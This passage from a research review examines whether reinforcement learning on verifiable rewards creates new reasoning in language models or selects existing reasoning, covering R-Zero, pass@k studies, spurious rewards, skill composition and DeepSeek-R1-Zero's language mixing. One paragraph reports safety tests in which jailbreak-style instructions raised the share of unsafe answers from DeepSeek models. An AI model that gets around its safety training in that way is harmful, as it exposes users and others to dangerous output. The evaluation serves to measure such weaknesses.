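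Wrong answers probably do not explain the whole decline. A smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to get worse when about 71% of its majority answers were still correct. Huang and colleagues suspect a form of model collapse, in which a model that trains only on its own output loses variety and amplifies its biases. Larger models took longer to decline, but models of every size tested eventually did.

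Later work has mostly tried to improve the questions or the checking. *R-Diverse* (2026) and *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) address the loss of variety. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) uses several Solvers and gives the Challenger an extra reward for questions on which the Solvers disagree. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a Judge to the Challenger and Solver. However, if the extra models had similar pretraining, they may make the same mistakes, so their agreement would not guarantee a correct answer.

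*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) reintroduces some human guidance. It builds on R-Zero's code and starts from Qwen3-8B-Base. The Solver's accuracy reward drops sharply whenever a new set of questions arrives, as it should if the questions keep getting harder. Faulty questions could also cause the drop, so it is not evidence of progress by itself.

### Extending the method beyond mathematics and code

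Questions that a model writes for itself are most useful where a program can check the answers. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that R-Zero would be difficult to apply to creative writing or dialogue, which have no single correct answer. *G-Zero* (2026) attempts self-play for such open-ended text.

A model that learns to reason about images usually needs some images to start with. *MM-Zero* (2026) avoids this by having a Proposer invent a visual idea and a question, and a Coder write a program that draws the image. A Solver then answers the question. The paper reports improvement on a wide range of benchmarks. The drawings replace a collection of training images, but the models that plan and code them have already learned from human data.

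*Dr. Zero* applies the method to search agents, models that look up information before they answer. A proposer writes difficult questions with checkable answers and adjusts them according to how well the solver does. The paper reports that the agents match or exceed strong baselines that learned from prepared questions and answers. But a search agent depends on the documents it can find, so it may still rely on human writing in the search results.

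*SPADE* (2026) describes similar work on Tool-R0, which trains models to use software tools. Like R-Zero, Tool-R0 performed better when separate models wrote and solved the tasks.

### The human contribution that remains

AZR and R-Zero remove two human contributions to reinforcement learning, the collection of questions and the reference answers. The others remain:

| Entry point | R1-Zero | AZR | R-Zero |
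|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Pretrained | Pretrained | Pretrained |
| Questions | Mostly from people | From the model | From the model |
| Reference answers | Mostly from people | From running programs | From the model's majority vote |
| Choice of what to reward | By people | By people | By people |
| Prompt | By people | By people | By people |
| Medium of thought | Human language | Human language and Python | Human language |

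The researchers also had to tell the models what kind of task to write. *R-Zero* prompts the Challenger to act as an expert who sets competition problems. The prompt lists fields such as algebra and geometry, and instructs the Challenger to write a problem that fewer than 30% of advanced secondary-school students could solve, without reusing famous contest problems. These instructions are useful only to a model that has already read about school mathematics and competitions.

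Human-written questions therefore still contribute indirectly. R-Zero's Challenger draws on what its base model learned from exam problems in pretraining, and AZR's proposer draws on programs that people wrote. Starting from random weights, neither model would write usable tasks often enough to learn from them. Cowsik and colleagues' networks started from random weights and created their own training material, but they learned prediction from it rather than problem-solving.

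## Whether the reward created new reasoning or selected what was there

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose about fivefold during reinforcement learning, and researchers disagree about how to explain such gains. Some think that outcome reward only makes the model more likely to use reasoning the base model could already produce. Others think it builds abilities that the base model lacked. Average accuracy would rise in either case, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

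### What pass@k measures

Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶) of finding at least one correct answer in 256 attempts. Averaged over a test, pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k at a large *k* estimates the share of problems the model can solve at all.

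Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. For example, if a base model solves each of the two problems on a test 2% of the time, its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is 99.4%. If the trained model solves one problem 90% of the time and never solves the other, its pass@1 rises to 45% and its pass@256 falls to 50%.

Guessing also raises scores more when *k* is large. AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random is right 0.1% of the time. It has a 23% chance of hitting the answer in 256 tries, and a 64% chance in 1,024. Guessing matters much less in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

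In practice, researchers sample *n* answers, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and count the correct ones, *c*. They then work out what share of all possible groups of *k* answers would contain a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. With four answers, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct answer, so pass@2 is 50%.

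### When base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found that base models overtake their trained versions when both get enough attempts. For mathematics, they mainly used zero-RL models that other researchers had trained from Llama-3.1-8B and from Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They gave both versions of each model the same prompt, without worked examples.

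The trained models did better at *k* = 1, but the base models passed them when *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at *k* = 128. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23. In one group of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that the starting model had not, but no longer solved four others.

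Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems. They tested the model on those problems and on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
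| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@256 on new problems fell by 0.8 points in the first 150 steps and by 4.4 in the last 300. Over those last 300 steps, accuracy rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 on new ones, which suggests that the model was mainly learning the particular problems it practised on. At 128 questions per step, the run went through its 2,000 problems about 29 times. R1-Zero went through its questions far fewer times, so its pass@256 may have fallen less.

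A comparison of six training algorithms also produced a milder result than the headline one. On the new problems, the trained models' pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, close to the base model's 69.1%, and on MATH-500 all six scored slightly above the base model. Training greatly improved average accuracy but left the number of solvable problems almost unchanged.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to AIME problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. In five of the six clear cases, they found at least one sound chain of thought. But one of the examples they print as correct contains two mistakes. In a problem about 900 residents and four kinds of possession, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then treats 437 + 468 as 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, giving the right answer, 73. Luck or memory may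 have contributed to such an answer, so the base model may be able to solve fewer problems by reasoning than pass@k indicates.

The researchers also measured perplexity, which reflects how surprising a text's tokens are to a model on average. For two AIME problems, the trained model's answers were about as unsurprising to the base model as the base model's own typical answers. But this average can hide a decisive step. In a 1,000-token answer, replacing one token that the base model was certain to choose with one it would choose one time in a million raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

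Pass@k can detect when training expands a model's reasoning ability. A Qwen model trained to imitate R1's answers scored above its base model at every *k*. The additional reasoning came from R1, but the test cannot show whether R1 gained it through reinforcement learning or through the pretraining of its much larger base model.

### Why AlphaGo Zero is different

Yue and colleagues contrast their results with AlphaGo Zero, which kept improving from a random start. They argue that a language model needs pretraining to find any reward, but that pretraining also keeps it close to familiar patterns, because answers that depart from them are usually nonsense and get no reward.

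This explanation is plausible, but the claim that a solution was "already in" the base model needs a limit on the number of attempts. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, a language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would solve every problem. AlphaGo Zero's random network also gave every legal move some probability. With 250 legal moves per turn, it would have played any particular sequence of 100 moves about once in 10²⁴⁰ games. Strong games were therefore possible from the beginning, but it would be odd to say that training merely selected them.

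*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes the two by what training can reach in practice. Making a rare but reachable answer more likely counts as elicitation. Creation requires changing how the system generates answers, which reinforcement learning can do when combined with search, interaction or new information. AlphaGo Zero's training loop included search, while R1-Zero had only its own chain of thought, in which it could try several approaches before answering.

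### Gains that the average conceals

Pass@256 can fall even while a model learns to solve new problems, if it loses the ability to solve a larger number of old ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers). Some initially unsolvable problems became solvable, while a growing number of others became unsolvable.

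They then trained only on questions that the model had solved a chosen number of times in eight attempts. Training on questions it had never solved raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks, while training on questions it solved more often could lower it. GRPO learns nothing from a group with no correct answer, so the model presumably solved some of the questions it had first failed in later attempts.

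*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers an explanation for the imbalance. Its experiments indicate that the network's representations hardly change during training and that the model relies on features it already has, so performance improves most on easy problems. Training on hard problems can let the model solve problems it couldn't before, but it then forgets how to solve some of the easy ones. It forgets less on subjects outside the training data, so the gains on hard problems can show up in pass@k there.

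*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses occur on problems where the base model can produce the correct answer, but it isn't the model's most common answer. Repeated attempts are useful on these problems. The paper recommends that researchers report how many such problems a model has lost along with its final score. The evidence covers one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

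These results weaken the argument that a falling pass@k means the model gained no new abilities. They do not show that the new abilities are large, since a problem with no success in 256 attempts may still have had a success rate of one in a thousand.

### Habits that training can build on

Other evidence comes from models that respond very differently to the same training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

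The researchers looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking results, abandoning a failing approach (backtracking), setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. The Qwen base model showed all four more often than Llama did. Qwen's scores began to climb sharply at about training step 30, as its answers grew longer and included more checking and backtracking.

Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that displayed these habits, which they generated with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After training on examples of backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning. It did equally well when all the example solutions were wrong but contained the right habits. Examples with an empty chain of thought, or one filled with meaningless tokens, left it at about 30–35%, so longer answers alone did not help.

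When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two. This is fairly pure selection, because the reward kept the habits that helped on this puzzle. The habits can come from ordinary text. When the researchers continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web pages they had filtered for such behaviour, the resulting model again matched Qwen's improvement.

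DeepSeek-V3-Base already reflected on some of its answers, so in this respect it was more like Qwen than Llama. The experiment by Gandhi and colleagues therefore suggests that R1-Zero's improvement depended on habits from pretraining. It doesn't rule out other gains, because they did not test whether the trained models could solve puzzles that the primed models never would.

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, removed a major uncertainty by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on open datasets. The text included three collections of solved mathematics problems, and each had a recognisable format:

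- TinyGSM contains 12.3 million problems with solutions in code.
- OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million, also with solutions in code but in another style.
- OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million solutions in ordinary language.

The researchers could therefore tell which collection an answer resembled. They trained the models by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with a reward for correct answers. One small model, already trained on all three collections, soon wrote almost entirely in the TinyGSM format. It switched during the first pass through the questions, and the switch coincided with the largest gain in accuracy. Pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end of training.

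The reward usually favoured the format in which the base model was most accurate, even if another was more common. One model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but moved to TinyGSM. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, a model with a similar initial mix moved to OpenMathInstruct1 instead, although its TinyGSM answers were more accurate, and its overall accuracy dropped. Outcome reward can thus amplify a less accurate format if pretraining has reinforced it enough.

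After training on the same mixture that led the small model to use code, the 1-billion-parameter model moved towards ordinary language. The most useful format therefore depends on the model's size, which limits what these experiments can show about the far larger DeepSeek-V3-Base. Zhao and colleagues also found gains that a change of format does not explain. A model that had seen only TinyGSM still improved, and training on GSM8K raised scores on harder competition problems.

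*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applied zero RL to ten base models and also found that their inherent abilities affected how advanced reasoning developed, as did the reward and the difficulty of the questions. It concludes that the training is "not merely reranking" existing answers. Yue and colleagues, however, used models from the same project as evidence that the training is mostly reranking. The models improved by one measure but did not expand by another, so the dispute is partly about which measure should count.

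### Gains from random rewards

The most extreme evidence for selection comes from rewards that contain no information about the answer. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under several kinds of reward and measured its accuracy on MATH-500. The table also includes a run with correct rewards on a single training example, for which they report almost as large a gain.

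| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the majority answer | 27.1 |
| Correct answer, one training example | 26.0 |
| Agreement with an incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Required format only | 13.8 |

A random reward favours right and wrong answers equally, so its effects should cancel out over many updates. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to GRPO's clip function, which limits how far an update can usefully change a probability. Suppose the limit is 20% up or down. A token with a probability of 1% reaches it at 0.8% or 1.2%. A token with a probability of 90% reaches the lower limit at 72%, but can't reach the upper limit because that would be 108%. Clipping therefore restrains decreases more than increases for common tokens, which makes the model's common habits more common.

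Qwen2.5-Math reasoned by writing code, without running it, in 65% of its answers before training with spurious rewards and in more than 90% afterward. Shao and colleagues found that these rewards often did not improve Llama 3 or OLMo-2.

Contamination may explain part of the result. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, cites a test in which models saw the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) therefore proposes that such training makes Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

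*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disagrees that contamination is the full explanation, because its training questions do not appear in the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's data. The model is therefore unlikely to have memorised those questions, but it could still have memorised the questions in a test such as MATH-500. *Checking the Checkers* considers the dispute unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping.

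*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) also removes the questions. The researchers trained an OLMo-2 checkpoint on random tokens and rewarded it by coin toss. When the prompt kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Training on the random tokens alone gave a very different result. The researchers saw the same contrast in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Training included no mathematics problems or correct answers to learn from, so the checkpoint must already have had the ability that it brought out.

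A gain of 48 points can therefore occur without any information about correctness, so R1-Zero's 62-point rise on AIME may not be a measure of new reasoning. The comparison is limited, however, because AIME problems are much harder than those on which random rewards worked well, and nobody has reported a comparable run on DeepSeek-V3-Base.

Contamination also affects the comparison by Yue and colleagues. A base model that has weakly memorized an answer may produce it once in 256 attempts and so appear able to solve the problem. Most of the models they tested belong to the Qwen2.5 family, although they found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B and on programming tasks.

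### New skills from old ones

A reward that only makes existing steps more likely can still produce multi-step solutions that the base model would almost never find. Suppose a problem needs four steps and the base model gets each of them right 5% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in 160,000 attempts, so even 256 attempts would almost always fail. If rewarded practice on shorter problems raises the success rate on each step to 50%, the model solves the whole problem once in 16 attempts.

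Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this idea with invented functions that change strings of letters. For instance, if *f* doubled every letter and *g* reversed the string, applying *f* and then *g* to "ab" would give "bbaa". A model first learned the individual functions by ordinary next-token training. Reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions then enabled it to handle combinations it had not seen, including those of more than two functions, while next-token training on the same data did not.

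The skill of combining also transferred to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations. Reinforcement learning on the individual functions alone was not enough. In a post about the work, Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier pass@k studies found no new skills because they used tasks the base model already did well.

An invented task avoids contamination and makes clear which skills the model started with. Similar effects appear with ordinary mathematics problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins problems so that the answer to one becomes part of the next. On three-part problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 40.3% after reinforcement learning on single problems and 69.4% after training on two-part problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 58.5% and 78.4%. These are average scores, so they do not show whether the base models could have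 solved the three-part problems with more attempts.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, returned to Countdown and represented each solution as a tree, with one branch for each part of the calculation. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers and with tree shapes absent from training. They learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and some lopsided shapes remained difficult.

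Other experiments failed to produce such combinations:

- In *OMEGA* (2025), models often exceeded 69% on the individual mathematical skills they practised, but mostly failed on problems that required two of them together. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.
- *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks improved the individual skills, but that training on individual skills did not reliably help with combinations.
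- In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts brought no improvement unless the model had first imitated two-part examples, even though it could already do each part.

The results of *OMEGA* agree with Yuan and colleagues' finding that training on separate skills is not enough. *Select and Improve* conflicts more directly with their work, because its models were trained on combinations of skills and still learned nothing.

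Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, suggests how both results can be right. The effect of reinforcement learning depends on whether the model can carry out the separate steps and whether it ever produces a complete solution during training. In Qu's experiments, models that performed every step reliably could still fail to improve if they never produced a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples that combined the steps was enough to start learning. Yuan and colleagues' models may have occasionally combined steps successfully from the start, while those in *Select and Improve* did not.

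### Watching new procedures form

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe studied this process in an artificial language where they could check every step. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a small network learned rules that replace a group of letters with a single one, such as "dff" with "b". It then had to reduce a long string to a single symbol. The reward depended only on the format and the final symbol. At difficulty 1, the step-by-step solution fitted within the 256-token limit, and each higher level needed one more step than the limit allowed.

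The pretrained network could rarely get past this limit, even with many attempts. Each level had 16 test problems.

| Attempts per problem | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 3 | Difficulties 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50.0% | 6.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 256 | 50.0% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 62.5% | 18.8% | 6.3% | 0% |

After reinforcement learning, the network reliably solved hard problems within 16 attempts, including some at levels it had not trained on. It did so with valid shortcuts that combined several rules in a single step, although pretraining had contained only the individual rules. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", it could replace "bae" with "a" directly.

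Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with fine-tuning the network on its own successful answers. Fine-tuning improved results faster at first, then levelled off. The network also found some shortcuts this way, but produced many more invalid ones. Imitation copies everything in a successful answer, including steps that contributed nothing, whereas GRPO also makes patterns common in failed answers less likely, which may be one reason learning from failures matters.

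The shortcuts began to spread at about iteration 5,000, and by about iteration 12,500 they outnumbered single rules. Anyone who stopped the training earlier would mainly have seen existing rules grow stronger. Abdulsalam and colleagues also cite ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning, which argues that longer training lets a model solve some problems that the base model fails even when sampled extensively. Yue and colleagues' run lasted 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, although the amount of training per step differs between experiments.

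This is strong evidence that outcome reward can build procedures that were practically absent before. However, the token limit makes the change look especially sharp, because the base network had often learned every rule it needed but ran out of tokens. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar result when they trained an existing language model, Qwen3-4B, to simplify logical circuits. After GRPO, the model found valid short solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before, and it could apply its new shortcuts to different variables.

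### How much pretraining is enough

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, varied what a model had learned before reinforcement learning. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic problems that needed between 2 and 10 operations. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems of different lengths. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which excluded lucky guesses.

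On problems of 2–10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128. On longer problems, training on problems of 11–14 operations consistently raised pass@128, by up to 42 percentage points. These training problems were slightly beyond the pretraining range, but the base model could still solve some of them with enough attempts. Training on much easier or much harder problems did not produce the same benefit.

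In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues placed the same arithmetic in an unfamiliar setting, such as a story about a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill when none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data came from the new setting. When 1% did, all of it two-operation problems, the model learned to solve problems with up to 20 operations in that setting.

The researchers conclude that the two sides have mostly tested problems of different difficulty. Reinforcement learning sharpens skills that pretraining covered well and extends those it covered only thinly. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes the same obstacle, which is that the problems that most require new reasoning provide no training signal.

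R1-Zero's questions varied widely in difficulty, so some were probably at the right level throughout training. Zhang and colleagues controlled the pretraining text, so they could set that level precisely. Outsiders cannot tell which combinations of skills DeepSeek-V3-Base's pretraining text had already covered.

### Evidence from inside the networks

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) looks for new abilities in the activations of trained models and concludes that training improves a model's choice of output without changing how it internally represents arithmetic errors. This fits the finding that reinforcement learning left most of R1-Zero's weights unchanged.

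*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features whose scores for involvement in reasoning were close to zero at the first checkpoints and clearly positive by the end of training. The researchers believe training built these features from scratch. But the features may be combinations of older ones, since a low early score does not show that those older features were missing.

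*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) combines an internal analysis with pass@k. It found that short training mainly taught a model to format its answers properly, and longer training modestly improved its reasoning. On 29 GSM8K problems, the model's answer changed from wrong to right. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and its average success rate on them was 23.5%. But GSM8K is easy for current models, so it leaves little room for a new ability to appear.

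### The missing test of R1-Zero

None of these experiments compares R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3-Base at a large *k*. Yue and colleagues tested base models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most of the controlled studies used far smaller ones.

DeepSeek's published averages don't establish how many AIME problems the base model could already solve. Its average of 15.6% on 30 problems means that it could solve at least five of them some of the time, but it might have been able to solve all 30. R1-Zero's average of 77.9% means that it could solve at least 24. If DeepSeek-V3-Base solved fewer than 24 even with a very large number of attempts at each, reinforcement learning must have increased the number of these problems it could solve in practice.

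That outcome seems unlikely, because the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B solved 23, though perhaps with some help from guessing or memory. Selection could therefore plausibly explain much of R1-Zero's gain on AIME. It is a less convincing explanation for the long answers R1-Zero came to write, which contain many successive attempts and checks. These answers resemble the combinations of familiar steps that reinforcement learning produced in the controlled experiments.

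The test would take fairly little compute. Sampling 1,024 answers to each of the 30 problems would produce 30,720 answers, as many as R1-Zero wrote in 60 training steps. With 1,024 blind guesses, the correct answer to an AIME problem would turn up 64% of the time, so researchers would also have to check the reasoning, or use programming problems published after the base model's training data ended.

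## What stayed human in R1-Zero's output and what drifted

R1-Zero's reward covered the final answer and the required tags, but not grammar, notation, tone or choice of language, so training could have changed all of these with little loss of reward. Comparing R1-Zero with its starting point, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and with DeepSeek-V3, a chat model that DeepSeek made from the same base with SFT and reinforcement learning, helps show what did change. *DeepSeek-R1* reports scores for all three models.

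### Notation and voice

The "aha moment" excerpt reads much like a textbook, with phrases such as "To solve the equation" and implication arrows between the steps. The reward required a particular format for the final answer, but the model could have written the earlier steps in any notation.

R1-Zero probably kept the inherited notation because it was useful. The base model had learned from many worked solutions what usually follows an equals sign or a square root. An invented symbol would have had no such associations, and training would have made it more common only if answers containing it were correct more often.

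R1-Zero also kept the style of mathematical writing. According to DeepSeek, it tends to write "we" or avoid first-person pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek gives no counts, and R1-Zero uses both pronouns in the same excerpt, writing "We started with the equation" and "Next, I could square both sides again".

### Factual knowledge

R1-Zero practised only on reasoning problems, but it did not lose the general knowledge it had learned from text.

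| Test | Content | V3-Base | R1-Zero | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects | 87.1 | 88.8 | 88.5 |
| MMLU-Redux | A corrected version of part of MMLU | 86.2 | 85.6 | 89.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 64.4 | 68.9 | 75.9 |
| C-Eval | Multiple-choice questions in Chinese | 90.1 | 92.8 | 86.5 |
| SimpleQA | Short questions about little-known facts | 20.1 | 30.3 | 24.9 |

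The MMLU and MMLU-Redux scores hardly changed. The 10-point rise on SimpleQA is harder to explain, because practice on olympiad problems does not teach a model obscure facts. R1-Zero may have become better at retrieving facts the base model had already learned, for instance by going through several possible answers before choosing one.

The scores of R1 and its three intermediate versions support this. They had the same pretraining, but their SimpleQA scores ranged from 17.8 to 30.1. This suggests that the scores depend on how a model uses its knowledge and how often it guesses, as well as how much knowledge it has.

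### Following instructions

R1-Zero was worse at following instructions than its base model. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model obeys requirements such as a given format, the base model scored 58.6 and R1-Zero 46.6. V3 scored 86.1. Training on text had given the base model some ability to follow instructions, and reinforcement learning weakened it.

One possible reason is that R1-Zero practised a single layout, so it never gained anything by adapting to a user's request.

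Results on two programming tests fit this explanation. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix faults in real software, R1-Zero scored 43.2 and V3 scored 42.0. On Aider-Polyglot, where models must write their changes in a prescribed editing format, R1-Zero scored 12.2 and V3 scored 49.6. The tests also differ in other ways, but R1-Zero's low Aider score may reflect its formatting more than its programming.

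R1-Zero also did poorly on open-ended requests, where another language model compares answers. It scored 24.7 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 53.6 on ArenaHard, while V3 scored 70.0 and 85.5. DeepSeek attributes the low scores to the narrow focus on reasoning tasks. The judging method may have added to the gap. To avoid favouring long answers, DeepSeek showed the judge only the summary that follows the chain of thought. It says elsewhere that R1-Zero's summaries gave only the final answer, so the judge would have seen little explanation.

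### Refusals and values

R1-Zero's rewards did not depend on whether a response was harmful, so any tendency to refuse dangerous requests would have had to come from pretraining. The pretraining text included answers by OpenAI's models, which sometimes refuse. For R1, DeepSeek trained a separate safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe, and used its scores as a reward.

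DeepSeek's safety report gives test results for V3 and R1 but not R1-Zero. Without the external filter that DeepSeek uses in its own service, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the questions and V3 to 17.6%. When DeepSeek added instructions designed to get around the models' safety training, the figures rose to 85.9% for R1 and 36.4% for V3.

An outside evaluation, *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), also compared R1 with V3 and found that R1 refused 67.6% of risky questions, somewhat more than V3. The two evaluations therefore rank the models differently, but one counted unsafe answers and the other mainly counted refusals.

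Neither result can substitute for testing R1-Zero, because both models had training that R1-Zero lacked. Giving the same harmful requests to R1-Zero and its base model would show whether reinforcement learning on mathematics and code weakened any caution the base model had learned from text, as it weakened instruction following.

### Mixing Chinese and English

DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. The company suggests this may be because the base model's pretraining text was mostly in those two languages and R1-Zero received no reward for keeping to one.

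The English training template may also have encouraged some of the mixing, because a prompt with a Chinese question contained both languages. DeepSeek does not discuss this.

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) measured language mixing in R1-Zero and several related models, using English and Chinese versions of 500 MATH problems. The counts of switches between languages ignore formulas. The table shows the results for the Chinese versions.

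| Model | Answers with a switch | Average switches per answer | Share of tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 32.2% | 9.95 | 2.53% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |

On the English versions, neither R1-Zero nor R1 switched languages. When R1-Zero mixed languages, it switched about twice per answer, compared with about 16 times for R1. But R1-Zero wrote a larger share of its text in the other language, so its switches led to longer passages.

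These results conflict with DeepSeek's account, in which R1-Zero mixed languages and R1 had a reward to prevent it. Li and colleagues suggest that their method may explain the difference. They always took the model's most probable next token, while DeepSeek sampled with some randomness. Their method would miss a language switch that was possible but never began with the most probable token. However, they tested R1 in the same way and found more switching than in R1-Zero.

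Li and colleagues identify reinforcement learning with outcome rewards as the stage that produces language mixing, but their evidence from DeepSeek's models is weak. R1-Zero, the only one of these models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, switched languages less often than its base model. Li and colleagues disregard the base model's score because it often rambled without stopping, so they have no reliable measure of language mixing before reinforcement learning. They call their conclusion preliminary because most of the other models also had supervised fine-tuning.

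Their better evidence comes from versions of Tina, a small reasoning model, saved during its reinforcement learning. Language mixing increased as training went on, and among answers to the same question, those with mixing were correct more often. GRPO would therefore have made mixing more common.

Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, tested R1, smaller models trained on its answers, and several other reasoning models, but lacked the computing resources to test R1-Zero. They measured mixing by entropy, which is zero when every line of the reasoning is in the same language and rises as the text divides more evenly between languages. On logic puzzles, R1's entropy was 0.02 for English questions, 0.08 for Chinese, 0.22 for Hindi and 0.48 for French. R1 thus still mixed languages despite the reward against it, though mostly when the question was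 in neither English nor Chinese, its main languages.

Language mixing also increased with the difficulty of the puzzles. On average, it was more common in the small models trained on R1's answers than in the models they started from. That training used only SFT, so a model can also learn to mix languages by imitation.

Wang and colleagues looked for an internal cause by decoding each layer's activity into its most likely token. When one of the small models answered questions in Hindi, the tokens decoded from its middle layers were mostly in the Latin alphabet, and Hindi script appeared only in the last layers. On harder puzzles, Latin script became more common in both the layers and the written reasoning. This supports DeepSeek's explanation, because it suggests that a model falls back on the languages it learned best in pretraining. But the comparison covers only seven levels of difficulty,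 and the trends in the layers and the written reasoning could have a common cause.

### Useful shortcut or harmless noise

R1-Zero's language mixing may be a useful departure from human habit that training kept because it led to more correct answers, or it may be noise that persisted because the reward did not penalise it.

Li and colleagues' examples from QwQ-32B-Preview show how mixing languages could help. When reasoning in Chinese, the model often used the English word "undefined", which is a single token with a precise mathematical meaning. The usual Chinese equivalents take two tokens, and one of them can also mean "meaningless". The model also used English for terms such as "polynomial long division". Other switches seem less useful. The model inserted stock English phrases such as "wait a minute", and sometimes changed to English altogether when it was stuck, often without solving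 the problem.

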